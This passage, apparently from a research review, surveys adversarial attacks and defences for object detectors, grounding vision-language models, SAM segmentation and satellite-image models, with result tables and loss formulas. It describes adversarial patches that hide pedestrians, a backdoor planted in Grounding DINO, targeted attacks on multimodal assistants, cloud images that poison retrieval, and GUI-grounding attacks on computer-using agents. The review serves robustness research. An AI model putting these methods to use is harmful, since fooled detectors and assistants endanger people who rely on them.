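| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.4 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 36.7 |
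| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 | 40.2 | 29.9 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 18.0 | 14.3 | 20.9 |
| *Grounding, special token* | | | | | | | | |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 35.4 | 56.7 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 29.5 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| *Grounding, ordinary text* | | | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 18.7 | 38.8 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
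| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.3 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that moving from detectors to grounding models does not reduce a system's vulnerability, but in their results on photographs, all five grounding models failed less often than every closed-set detector. The only two detectors that did better than InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B were open-vocabulary. With about 300 images per model, however, a failure rate near 50% has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the gaps between RT-DETRv2, InternVL3-2B, PaliGemma 2-3B and Grounding DINO Base are too small to be reliable.

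Several rankings changed on the Waymo scenes. The rate for RT-DETRv2 rose by 18.5 points, while the rate for YOLO26s fell by 26.6. PaliGemma 2-3B went from one of the more vulnerable models to one of the least vulnerable, and the rate for Qwen3-VL-2B doubled, to about the level of YOLO26s. Only LFM2.5-VL-3B and MiniCPM-V 4.6 stayed below 15% on both sets.

A low conditional rate doesn't make a model useful, because the rate excludes people the model misses anyway. InternVL3-2B found only 305 of the 999 Waymo pedestrians when they wore the grey square, and about 197 when they wore the adversarial patch. MiniCPM-V 4.6 found 51.1% of the pedestrians without a patch, 36.6% with the grey square and about 33% with the adversarial patch, so most of its loss came from the grey square. Someone trying to avoid detection benefits whether a patch deceives the model or just blocks its view.

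### Missing boxes and misplaced boxes

The closed-set detectors nearly always failed by returning no box, as did the two grounding models with a special opening token when tested on photographs. When Qwen3-VL-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B failed, they always returned a box in the wrong place, sometimes on the patch but more often elsewhere.

A box drawn around the patch gives the wrong position and size for the person. Suppose the person's true box is 60 pixels wide and 180 high, and the patch measures 30 by 30. A box drawn tightly around the patch has an IoU with the true box of 900/10,800, or about 0.08. If a vehicle judges distance by the height of the box, it will place the person at six times the true distance.

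Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones. A planner that receives a well-formed box from a grounding model has no score indicating that the box is wrong, whereas an empty answer reveals the failure. An empty answer does reveal the failure if the system already expects a person, such as one it has been told to follow, but a pedestrian alarm also gets an empty answer when the road is empty. A system could catch some misplaced boxes by comparing them with earlier frames or with another sensor. Which failure is worse depends on the task, but catching a wrong box requires an extra check that many systems may not have.

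Some models also failed in different ways on different datasets. On the Waymo scenes, InternVL3-2B almost stopped returning empty answers and misplaced its boxes in 29.5% of cases, up from 1.0% on photographs. Both versions of Grounding DINO also shifted toward misplaced boxes, while the closed-set detectors and YOLO-World still failed mostly by returning nothing. A grounding model tested on ordinary photographs may therefore fail differently on the road.

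### Thresholds and badly fitted attacks

The comparison between closed-set and open-vocabulary detectors depends heavily on the confidence threshold. Liang and colleagues first used the common thresholds of 0.5 for closed-set detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones, then varied them.

| Detector | cASR at threshold 0.1 (%) | At the usual threshold (%) | At the highest threshold tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
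| YOLO11s | 67.2 | 78.3 | 83.8 |
| YOLO26s | 40.7 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 68.6 |
| YOLO-World | 11.1 | 18.2 | 23.1 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 4.5 | 63.6 | 81.2 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 3.6 | 54.9 | 77.4 |

At a threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO looks more robust than any grounding model, and two of the closed-set detectors do better than InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B. The patches evidently pushed Grounding DINO's scores below 0.3 but seldom below 0.1. Lowering the threshold also lets through more false boxes, which this test ignores because it accepts any correct box. An attacker who knew about the lower threshold could keep optimizing the patch or use a larger one.

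The overlap criterion matters too. When Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, the rate for Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. If a box of the right size slides sideways by a fraction s of its width, then

IoU = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

A predicted box can be shifted by a third of its width and still reach an IoU of 0.5, but by only about 5% to reach 0.9. Many of the additional failures may therefore be boxes that still cover most of the person. These errors wouldn't hide anyone from the detector, but they would matter to a robot arm that has to grasp something.

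The low rates for grounding models that write coordinates as text probably reflect the attack as much as the models. The attack lowers the probability of an opening token, which works poorly against a model that writes coordinates without needing that token. Targeting the coordinates themselves would suit these models better. *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) had already described three such attacks with pixel perturbations: one makes every box wrong, one moves all boxes to a single place chosen by the attacker, and one swaps the boxes of different objects. The 2026 comparison does not show how MiniCPM-V 4.6 or LFM2.5-VL-3B would do against a patch with one of these goals.

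Each model was also tested against only one patch, and all the patches were optimized with the same learning rate, which may have suited some models better than others. The grey square is a fairly weak control, since even an unoptimized busy pattern could confuse a model. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), an early study of patches against closed-set detectors, used several controls, including one that merely resembled an optimized patch.

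Liang and colleagues pasted the patches into the images digitally instead of printing them, so the tests leave out folds in the cloth, shadows, perspective and camera blur. The patches for detectors contain fine patterns, which blur could remove. The patches for grounding models contain shapes that resemble text, as did the perturbations against Δ²LLaVA. The study does not show whether either kind would work on a real shirt.

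### Changing the words of the prompt

An operator can change a text prompt at any time, so a patch made for one wording may have to work for another. Liang and colleagues kept each grounding model's patch fixed and tried three paraphrases of the prompt.

| Model | cASR with the training prompt (%) | Range over three paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 39.2–57.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 28.0–45.9 |
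| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 17.1–17.9 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 1.3–2.3 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 19.7–42.7 |

The patch for MiniCPM-V 4.6 worked better with every unfamiliar prompt than with the one used to make it. Changing "Locate the person" to "Identify the person", along with some other wording, raised the rate to 42.7%. An attack optimized for that second prompt should do at least as well. The model therefore seems to rank as the most robust of the eleven only because of the prompt used to make the patch.

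With LFM2.5-VL-3B, by contrast, rewording the request almost disabled the patch. Rewording would be an easy defence if the effect proved reliable, but an attacker who expected it could optimize the patch over many wordings, as attackers already do with poses.

Liang and colleagues did not vary the prompt for open-vocabulary detectors. If such a detector scores a region by the dot product of its vector r with the prompt's vector t, a new prompt with vector t′ gives

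r · t′ = r · t + r · (t′ − t)

The patch has lowered the first term, but the optimization did not include the second, which determines whether the person is detected again. The second term is small when the two prompts have nearly the same vector, so replacing "person" with a close synonym may do little to restore the detection. The attacker can again cover several prompts by lowering the highest score among them. In Grounding DINO, the text also influences which regions the detector examines, so the formula is only approximate.

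Some older evidence suggests that a patch can suppress detection of more than its target class. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* reports that a patch optimized to hide people also lowered the detection of almost all the other classes in a 20-class dataset. That test used closed-set detectors, but if open-vocabulary detectors share the weakness, an operator who searches for "backpack" or "rifle" instead of "person" may not avoid the patch's effect.

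An attacker who can edit the prompt can ask for a different object and has little need of a patch, but in most detection systems the operator writes the prompt. An operator who pays someone else to adapt the detector faces a separate threat. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) showed that this person can plant a backdoor in Grounding DINO that makes objects disappear or change class when a small trigger is present.

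### Small changes to every pixel

Attackers who can edit the image file can attack a detector without adding a visible patch. Researchers usually measure the effect of these attacks with mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or places boxes inaccurately.

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, tested 26 detectors with perturbations of up to 10/255. They computed the perturbations on groups of two or four other detectors, most of them older closed-set models. Grounding DINO lost between 4% and 9% of its mAP, compared with 2.5% to 2.9% from random noise of the same size. DETR, an older closed-set transformer, lost up to 25%. Scores fell most on small objects. The smaller version of Grounding DINO lost 14% to 17% of its score on objects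 of less than about 32 by 32 pixels, but 4% to 8% on large ones.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer detectors may be more robust because of their design and larger training sets. Their white-box results are consistent with this: GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector, lost 14.85% of its mAP, while a small version of the older YOLOv3 lost 43.38%. But their attack was weak. It ran for only ten steps, and its white-box version reduced DETR's mAP by just 8%, the smallest loss of the seven models in that test.

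A stronger attack almost destroyed the same kind of DETR model. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, also used ten steps and allowed changes of only 8/255, but DETR's mAP fell from 42.1 to 0.97. Their attack ignores the detector's output. It targets attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each part of the image contributes to its representation of every other part. If Zₜₛ is the score that sets how much position t draws from position s, one version of the attack minimizes

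average over t and s of ( Zₜₛ(x + δ) )²

where t covers the positions inside detected objects. When all scores are zero, each position draws equally from the whole image, and the representation of a dog loses its connection to the dog's own surroundings.

Jayasundara and colleagues also attacked DINO, a closed-set detector unrelated to the DINOv2 encoder. Reversing the order of the attention scores reduced a large version's mAP from 56.8 to 1.44, while random noise left it at 56.2. A version with over a billion parameters fell from 62.1 to 11.56, so greater size gave only modest protection. Perturbations computed on DETR also lowered a smaller DINO model's mAP from 49.2 to 12.19, so an attacker doesn't always need the target model's weights.

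These results are relevant because Grounding DINO extends DINO with text. Jayasundara and colleagues did not test Grounding DINO, and the added text layers might change the outcome. Still, the small losses Nguyen and colleagues measured are poor evidence that Grounding DINO would withstand an attack designed for its architecture.

Systems that locate objects with CLIP inherit the weakness of its encoder. *VEAttack* (2025) describes an attack on the image encoder alone. With a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 100 steps, the attack reduced the accuracy of ReCLIP, which uses CLIP to find the object that a phrase describes, from 48.2% to 27.1% on one standard test. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (2025) applies targeted and untargeted perturbations to models that locate buttons and other elements in a screenshot. An error in such a model could make a software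 agent that operates a computer click the wrong button.

### Defences borrowed from closed-set detectors

Nguyen and colleagues list several defences for detectors, including training on attacked images, removing noise from the input, and finding and erasing patches, but did not test any. Liang and colleagues compared only undefended models.

Median smoothing runs a detector on many noisy copies of an image and combines the resulting boxes by taking medians, since a majority vote doesn't work for coordinates. Like randomized smoothing for classifiers, it provably limits how far the output can move if the attacker's change to the image is small enough. Patches can make much larger changes. Altering all 2,700 values in a colour patch of 30 by 30 pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the image an L2 distance of √2,700 × 0.3, or about 16, while denoised smoothing on ImageNet certifies distances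 of around 1.

A filter that erases patches suits this threat better, and an operator could put one in front of any of the eleven models without retraining them. A convincing test would have to include a patch optimized both to escape the filter and to suppress the bounding box.

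## Promptable segmentation models

A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to an object, whereas a detector only draws a box around it. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, segments whatever the user indicates with a point or a box. It returns a mask (a map of the object's pixels) but does not name the object. SAM 2 does the same for video, and SAM 3 also accepts short phrases such as "white car".

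### One encoding for every prompt

SAM's image encoder E, a large vision transformer, turns the image x into a grid of features. A small decoder D combines these features with the prompt p and gives each pixel a score:

y = D( E(x), p )

Pixels with positive scores form the mask. If a user clicks on ten objects in an image, the decoder runs ten times, but the encoder, which does most of the computation, runs only once.

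The image encoder in a promptable segmentation model never receives the prompt, which helps an attacker. A perturbation that ruins the encoder's features therefore spoils the mask for every later prompt. A perturbation computed through the decoder for one prompt only has to change that prompt's mask, so it may leave the features of other objects usable.

### Removing, enlarging and choosing a mask

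Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, were the first to study such attacks in detail. Since SAM gives no class name to falsify, they mainly tried to make the mask disappear. They used PGD to

minimize Σᵢ ( max{ yᵢ(x + δ), −10 } + 10 )²

where yᵢ is the score of pixel i. Background pixels usually score around −10, and the max stops the attack from wasting effort on pixels that are already lower.

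IoU measures the overlap between the masks before and after the attack, so an unchanged mask scores 1. With full access to SAM and a perturbation budget of 8/255, ten steps of PGD reduced the average IoU to 0.05. A single step reduced it only to 0.48.

To enlarge a mask, an attacker would raise the scores of pixels outside the object until they become positive. Producing a chosen mask requires positive scores inside the chosen shape and negative scores elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried this with hand-made shapes, the mask of another object in the same image, and masks from other images. They report that it worked in most cases. A chosen mask can be more useful to an attacker than an empty one because it looks like a normal result.

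The early attack transferred less well. A perturbation computed for one point left an overlap of 0.42 when the user clicked on a different point. Optimizing over 100 points reduced the overlap to 0.12, and using 400 points reduced it to 0.10. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the prompt, but has to optimize over many possible ones. Perturbations computed on models that assign class labels had only partial success against SAM.

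### Attacks that hold across prompts

*Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes several later attacks on SAM. UAD (2024) uses a simulated deformation of the image to disrupt the encoder's features, without any prompt. DarkSAM (2024) uses a universal perturbation. Region-level attacks are designed to stop SAM from segmenting particular objects.

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, looked for features that matter for both point and box prompts. They set each feature channel to zero in turn and measured how much the output changed. They then took the channels that ranked in the top five for both prompt types and perturbed the image to push them towards the negative of their normal values.

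An attack counted as successful only if the overlap with the original mask fell below 0.5 for both a point prompt and a box prompt. The table shows success rates on COCO and on SA-1B, the dataset used to train SAM.

| Budget | SAM, COCO (%) | SAM, SA-1B (%) | SAM 2, COCO (%) | SAM 2, SA-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5.7 | 20.4 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| 8/255 | 15.7 | 36.2 | 8.5 | 19.1 |
| 16/255 | 60.2 | 75.6 | 32.8 | 36.9 |

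On COCO at 16/255, attacks computed for points alone or boxes alone succeeded on 11.4% and 35.7% of SAM's images.

SAM 2 looked much more robust than SAM in these tests. Zhou and colleagues found an even larger gap with DarkSAM, which at 10/255 cut SAM's segmentation score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. They suggest that SAM 2's design and more varied training data made it more robust. Stronger attacks have since removed most of this apparent advantage.

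### How an error persists in SAM 2

In SAM 2, the user normally gives a prompt only in the first frame. The model combines that frame's features with the raw mask scores to form a memory, which it keeps for the whole video. It also keeps memories of recent frames. For each new frame with features F, it draws on the stored memories B through attention:

A = softmax(F Bᵀ) B + F

The decoder computes the new mask from A, and that mask's scores go into the next memory. A false first memory can therefore affect every later frame, and each wrong mask adds another false memory.

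Zhou and colleagues built a universal perturbation that corrupts the features of each frame and makes the encoder treat consecutive frames as unrelated. With point prompts and a budget of 10/255, it reduced the smallest SAM 2 model's average overlap with the true masks to 34–42% on three video datasets, whereas SAM 2 models averaged more than 76% on clean data. A DarkSAM perturbation computed on the first frame did little damage even at 32/255, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that attacking that frame alone has limited effect.

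Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, offer an explanation. An attack can empty the first mask and still leave faint traces of the object in the raw scores. These traces enter the memory, so the model may find the object again later. Their universal attack, AUV, therefore targets the memory itself. In the first frame it minimizes

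‖ E′ − E₀ ‖² + exp( −10 ‖ E′ − E₁ ‖² )

where E′ is the attacked memory, E₁ the clean memory and E₀ the memory that an empty mask would produce, with squared distances averaged over all entries. In later frames it makes A as uniform as possible across the image, so that no location stands out as the object.

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractAttack, which is designed to make SAM 2 follow the wrong object. The attack runs the model on clean and attacked versions of a video side by side. It collects regions that resemble the target, appear in candidate masks the decoder rejected, or attract attention under attack. It then lowers the target's scores and raises those of the collected regions, using a new perturbation for each video.

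The table compares results on DAVIS, a set of short videos, with a correct mask as the prompt. The score, out of 100, averages the accuracy of the mask's area and outline. The two groups used different selections of videos.

| Tested by | Attack | Model | Frames changed | Budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues' method | SAM 3 | all | 10/255 | 92.2 | 55.4 |
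| | AUV | SAM 3 | all | 10/255 | 92.2 | 8.4 |
| | AUV | SAM 3 | first only | 10/255 | 92.2 | 23.3 |
| | AUV | SAM 3 | all | 4/255 | 92.2 | 55.6 |
| | AUV | SAM 2.1-B+ | all | 10/255 | 89.0 | 12.1 |
| Gebremedhin and colleagues | DistractAttack | SAM 2.1-L | all | 8/255 | 91.9 | 59.4 |
| | DistractAttack | SAM 2.1-L | first only | 4/255 | 91.9 | 15.9 |

Changing only the first frame can thus be enough to spoil a video's segmentation, contrary to the earlier conclusion. DistractAttack did more damage this way than by changing every frame at twice the budget, probably because the every-frame version has to use the same perturbation throughout. An attacker who can edit the whole video could still choose to edit only the first frame, so the 59.4 figure understates the danger.

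AUV's results at larger budgets may also understate how strong an attack can be. On MOSEv2, a harder set of videos, SAM 3 scored 24.6 at 10/255 but 21.0 at 4/255, so the search at the larger budget must have failed to find stronger perturbations.

The evidence for transfer to unknown models is weaker. AUV requires the victim model's weights, and Shen and colleagues optimized a separate perturbation for each type of model. DistractAttack's first-frame perturbations transferred well among five trackers with different rules for managing memory, which shows that changing these rules offers little protection. But all five trackers use the same SAM 2.1 weights, so the result doesn't show whether the attack would work on a model with a different encoder. Perturbations also transferred between the four sizes of SAM 2.1, but these models are closely related.

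### Text prompts in SAM 3

Given a phrase, SAM 3 searches an image for every matching object. It estimates the probability that the concept is present in the image and multiplies each object's score by that estimate. An attacker who lowers this estimate can suppress all matching objects at once.

*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) targets these combined scores with a universal perturbation that also disrupts the image features and the shape of any remaining masks. They report that the perturbation transferred to SAM 3.1 and to video without further optimization. Combining several prompts, briefly fine-tuning part of the model and filtering results over time gave only limited recovery.

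*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) also links failed segmentation to low confidence that the object exists. Its attack covers point, box and text prompts together. For text, a language model generates phrases with similar meanings, and the attack focuses on the one hardest to defeat.

Shen and colleagues optimized AUV only with masks, but it also worked on text prompts. On one set of videos, it reduced a combined score for finding and tracking the named objects from 60.7 to 8.5 out of 100. The researchers attribute this transfer to the model's memory, which is almost the same whichever type of prompt the user chooses. Across masks, points and boxes, memories of the same object had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98, while the similarity between decoder features was as low as 0.61.

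AUV also worked on single images, where SAM 3 has no earlier frames to draw on. In a test where phrases described objects in photographs, average overlap fell from 60.9% to 12.2%. Memory therefore can't fully explain the effect, and the perturbation must also damage the features that the encoder extracts from the image.

### Robust SAM's defence

Long and colleagues also proposed a defence that changes only 512 of SAM's roughly 94 million parameters. It takes the weights W of the convolutional layers at the end of the encoder and splits them by singular value decomposition:

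W = U P Vᵀ

U and V contain fixed directions, and the diagonal matrix P sets the weight of each direction. The defence trains only the diagonal entries of P, using attacked images and their correct masks. Training so few values takes little compute and limits how much the model can change.

The table shows average overlap with the correct masks, in percent. The attack is the paper's own cross-prompt attack at 16/255. All the training images came from VOC, a dataset of everyday objects.

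| Dataset | Attacked: SAM | Attacked: Robust SAM | Clean, box: SAM | Clean, box: Robust SAM | Clean, point: SAM | Clean, point: Robust SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 6.4 | 35.0 | 87.1 | 80.9 | 53.5 | 71.3 |
| COCO | 5.9 | 29.6 | 78.8 | 64.2 | 38.1 | 54.8 |
| SA-1B | 8.1 | 36.0 | 94.0 | 74.0 | 32.0 | 28.7 |

The defence recovers a substantial part of the lost overlap, but it lowers scores on clean images by 6 to 20 points with box prompts. Results with point prompts improved on VOC and COCO, perhaps because a single point is ambiguous. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person, and training on VOC probably biased the model towards whole objects.

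These gains are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows of the defence. The main experiments use attacked images prepared in advance and include no attack recomputed on the adapted weights. Robust SAM changes only 512 parameters, so an attacker can compute gradients through it as easily as through SAM.

Gebremedhin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own version of the defence for SAM 2.1-L. They trained it on attacked videos, then recomputed DistractAttack against the defended model. They scored tracking by the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes, which was 0.836 on clean videos. When the attack changed every frame, the defence raised the score from 0.420 to 0.515, recovering about 23% of the loss. When the attack changed only the first frame, the defence raised the score from 0.076 to 0.129, recovering about 7%. Giving less weight to memories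 with low confidence raised the scores only slightly further, to 0.532 and 0.133.

This test suggests that adjusting so few parameters offers little protection against an adaptive attacker. It doesn't measure the robust accuracy of Robust SAM itself, because both the model and the attack differ from those in the original paper.

### What a wrong mask does

When SAM 2.1-L tracked a target after the first-frame attack, it returned an empty mask in 65.7% of the frames in which the target was visible. In another 9.3%, its mask missed the target completely. As with boxes, an operator who expects to see the target is less likely to notice a misplaced mask than a missing one.

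This attack computed its perturbation from the prompted frame and the next 19 frames, but someone altering a live feed could not see those later frames in advance. Using the first frame alone was nearly as effective, leaving a tracking score of 0.131. The attacker would still have to know which frame the operator would prompt. AUV avoids this problem because it can start mid-video. When AUV started at frame 20 on DAVIS, SAM 3's score fell by at least half in 88% of the later frames that the model had handled correctly without an attack.

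Gebremedhin and colleagues and Shen and colleagues score masks and tracks, and do not test what happens when someone measures an object from its mask or uses the mask as a training label. Overlap gives only loose limits on measurement errors. If a mask has IoU q with the true object, then

q ≤ (area of the mask) / (area of the object) ≤ 1/q

At an IoU of 0.5, the measured area can be anywhere from half to twice the true area. Removing the mask leads to an underestimate, and enlarging it leads to an overestimate. A mask of the right size in the wrong place gives the correct area, so a plausibility check on the area would not reveal the error.

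In automatic labelling, an attack can affect more than the attacked image, because a model trained on the false mask may learn the error. A person checking the labels would easily spot an empty mask but might accept a neat outline of the wrong object. An attacker who supplies many images could use the same universal perturbation on all of them. Labelling systems such as Grounded SAM use Grounding DINO to find objects and SAM to outline them, so an attacker can target either model. Measuring the harm would require training a model on the resulting labels and testing it on clean images.

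## Remote-sensing and geospatial models

Remote sensing is the observation of the ground from satellites, aircraft and drones. Researchers have built foundation models for the resulting images using designs first applied to ordinary photographs. Masked-image encoders such as SatMAE learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. RemoteCLIP applies CLIP's contrastive training to overhead images and their captions. GeoChat is a LLaVA-style multimodal assistant that answers questions about overhead images and can locate objects in them.

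### How overhead images differ

Images taken from directly overhead show roofs instead of fronts and have no natural "up". Objects in them are often tiny. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a car covers about 15 by 6 pixels, and at 10 metres per pixel it is smaller than one pixel.

Many satellites also record light that people cannot see. *Geospatial foundation models for image analysis* (2024) describes Prithvi, an encoder from NASA and IBM that takes six spectral bands: red, green, blue, one near-infrared and two short-wave infrared. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they can work at night and through cloud. Satellites return to the same place repeatedly, so a new image can be compared with older ones.

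### Clouds, blur and missing data

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, measured how well such models perform on degraded images. The 12 disturbances, each applied at five strengths, were changes in brightness, cloud, haze, two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, compression, missing strips of data, rotation, scaling and shifting. They left out rotation, scaling and shifting for the three tasks that involve language.

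The table shows how many points the models' scores fell on average. Each range runs from the least to the most affected model in the family.

| Task | Masked-image encoders | CLIP-type encoders | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | 12.2–29.4 | 5.1–8.3 | 3.9–5.0 |
| Segmentation | 8.6–10.4 | 5.2–7.8 | – |
| Object detection | 5.5–8.5 | 5.5–6.4 | – |
| Captioning | – | – | 1.0–3.9 |
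| Question answering | – | – | 0.2–1.6 |
| Locating a described object | – | – | 2.2–5.6 |

Li and colleagues suggest that masked-image encoders degrade more because they learn to reproduce fine detail, which blur and noise destroy. Motion blur cut the classification accuracy of one such encoder, ScaleMAE, from 75.8% to 17.5%. But learning fine detail helps in segmentation, where ScaleMAE's average overlap on disturbed images was 60.0%, compared with 50.3% for the best CLIP-type encoder.

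A small drop in accuracy can also mean that a model already performed poorly on clean images. The assistant LHRS-Bot answered 35.72% of questions correctly on clean images and the same share under seven of the nine disturbances, which suggests that its answers hardly depended on the image.

REOBench contains no optimized attacks, so the table gives no evidence about which family would best resist an attacker. The benchmark also leaves out radar and images with many spectral bands.

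### Targeted attacks on assistants

*GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, July 2026) took the kind of targeted transfer attack that others had used against commercial assistants and applied it to overhead images. Its surrogates were five ordinary CLIP models with no training specific to satellite images.

The attack compares the two images as wholes and in parts. It first ranks the patches of the attacked image by how much attention they receive and how strongly that attention affects the similarity to the target. It keeps the top half, then minimizes

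L = [ 1 − cos(z, zₜ) ] + 0.5 · [ 1 − average over i of cos(zᵢ, rᵢ) ]

Here z and zₜ are the whole-image vectors of the attacked image and the target, zᵢ is the vector of a selected patch, and rᵢ is a mixture of the target's patch vectors, weighted towards those that match zᵢ best. The attack runs for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and randomly shuffles blocks of the image at each step.

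Fu and colleagues tested seven assistants and reported captioning results for six, using 500 image pairs from two collections (UCM and SIRI-WHU). A language model judged success, with a similarity threshold of 0.5. The first four columns use UCM images as sources and SIRI-WHU images as targets, and the last column reverses them. The "Bard attack" is the 2023 attack on Google's assistant.

| Assistant | AttackVLM (%) | FOA-Attack (%) | Bard attack (%) | GeoThreat (%) | GeoThreat, reversed (%) |
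|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 42.0 | 57.4 | 64.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.6 | 23.8 | 47.2 | 73.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.0 | 48.6 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.8 | 15.2 | 29.6 | 50.0 | 70.6 |
| GeoChat | 30.2 | 37.4 | 45.2 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| TEOChat | 38.2 | 53.4 | 59.8 | 70.8 | 72.6 |

GeoChat and TEOChat, the two assistants trained on overhead images, did about as badly as LLaVA-1.5, so this training seems to offer little protection. An attacker doesn't need a satellite model to exploit the weakness. Fu and colleagues also report that the two were more vulnerable than the others in a classification test, but the captioning results don't show this.

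Much of GeoThreat's lead may come from shuffling blocks. With only the whole-image term, the attack succeeded on 61.8% of images against LLaVA-1.5, compared with 18.6% for AttackVLM, which also matches whole-image vectors on the same surrogates. The patch term added another 11 points. Fu and colleagues also attribute the strength of the Bard attack, the best of the older methods here, to shuffling. Shuffling may help because overhead scenes often repeat similar objects without a fixed arrangement.

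These tests used 224-by-224-pixel images, which would cover a square about 67 metres wide at 30 centimetres per pixel. Analysts usually cut much larger scenes into tiles, and an attacker who doesn't know where the tile boundaries will be would need a perturbation that survives shifting and rescaling. Fu and colleagues report results only at a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the attacks on commercial assistants were much weaker at smaller budgets.

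### Clouds that mislead a search

Some systems look up reference texts before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An encoder such as RemoteCLIP finds the texts whose vectors lie closest to the image's, and an assistant then answers using both the texts and the image. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, disrupted the lookup by adding artificial clouds to the image. Their attack, CloudWeb, produces the image

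x′ = (1 − A) · [ (1 − β)x + βC ] + A · C

where C is the colour of the cloud, β the strength of a general haze and A the opacity of the cloud at each pixel. The attacker searches for the cloud texture, opacity and haze that bring the image closest to texts about weather and push texts about the real scene down the ranking. The search tries out candidate clouds and improves the best ones, which took about 43 seconds per image. It needs no gradients, but it does need a copy of an encoder.

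The table shows how often a text about weather appeared among the first five results for 700 images.

| Encoder used for the search | No clouds (%) | Clouds without optimization (%) | Optimized on the same encoder (%) | Optimized on GeoRSCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| RemoteCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 18.1 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 23.3 |
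| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.9 | 22.1 | 39.3 | 32.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.4 | 11.3 | 19.9 | 26.9 |

Clouds optimized directly against RemoteCLIP had a fairly low success rate, but clouds optimized against GeoRSCLIP, another CLIP-type encoder for overhead images, fooled RemoteCLIP twice as often. The same happened with two other encoders. The direct search must have missed more effective clouds, so its success rates understate how vulnerable these encoders are.

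Han and colleagues then gave the retrieved texts to assistants for the 303 images on which the attack on GeoRSCLIP had succeeded. Qwen2.5-VL newly mentioned weather in 172 answers, which is 57% of these images but only 25% of all 700. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 changed its answer from "many buildings" to no buildings. However, the assistants apparently saw the clouded images too, so the clouds themselves may have caused some of these changes. The real harm is that answers lose information about the ground, since mentioning clouds in a clouded picture isn't necessarily wrong.

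The clouds are also visible. When Han and colleagues showed one altered image to 30 people, 21 judged the clouds artificial.

### Few attacks on satellite encoders

Published optimized attacks on masked-image encoders such as SatMAE and Prithvi seem to be rare or nonexistent. The closest evidence comes from general encoders, whose features Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) disrupt without knowing the downstream task in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. The same approach should apply to satellite encoders with public weights, such as Prithvi, but how well it would work is an open question.

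RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP have received a little more attention. In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) computed one universal perturbation that resembles warm, turbulent air and added it to images described as infrared. It changed the predicted category for 50.6% of images with RemoteCLIP and 51.7% with GeoRSCLIP. The perturbation budget was 100/255, about 39% of the full range and far larger than in most attacks. Plain, unoptimized stripes within the same budget changed 41.3% and 37.8% of predictions, respectively. These rates include changes from one wrong category to another.

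Some of the test images were probably not infrared. Su and colleagues selected them by excluding images whose file names or metadata mentioned RGB colour, and several of the source collections contain mainly colour images. Their results are therefore better evidence about large, smooth patterns than about thermal cameras.

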